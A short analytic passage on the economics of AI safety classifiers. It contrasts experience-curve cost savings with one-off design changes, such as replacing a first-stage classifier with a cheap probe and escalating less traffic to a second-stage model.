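The two explanations imply different savings over the next few years. On an experience curve, every doubling of traffic brings the same percentage saving. If the savings come from design changes, some can happen only once. Anthropic has already replaced its first-stage classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute, so it can't make that saving again. The remaining options are to escalate less traffic, which needs a more accurate probe, or to make the second stage smaller, which needs better small models. A more accurate probe depends on safeguards research, while better small models could be a by-product of general progress.
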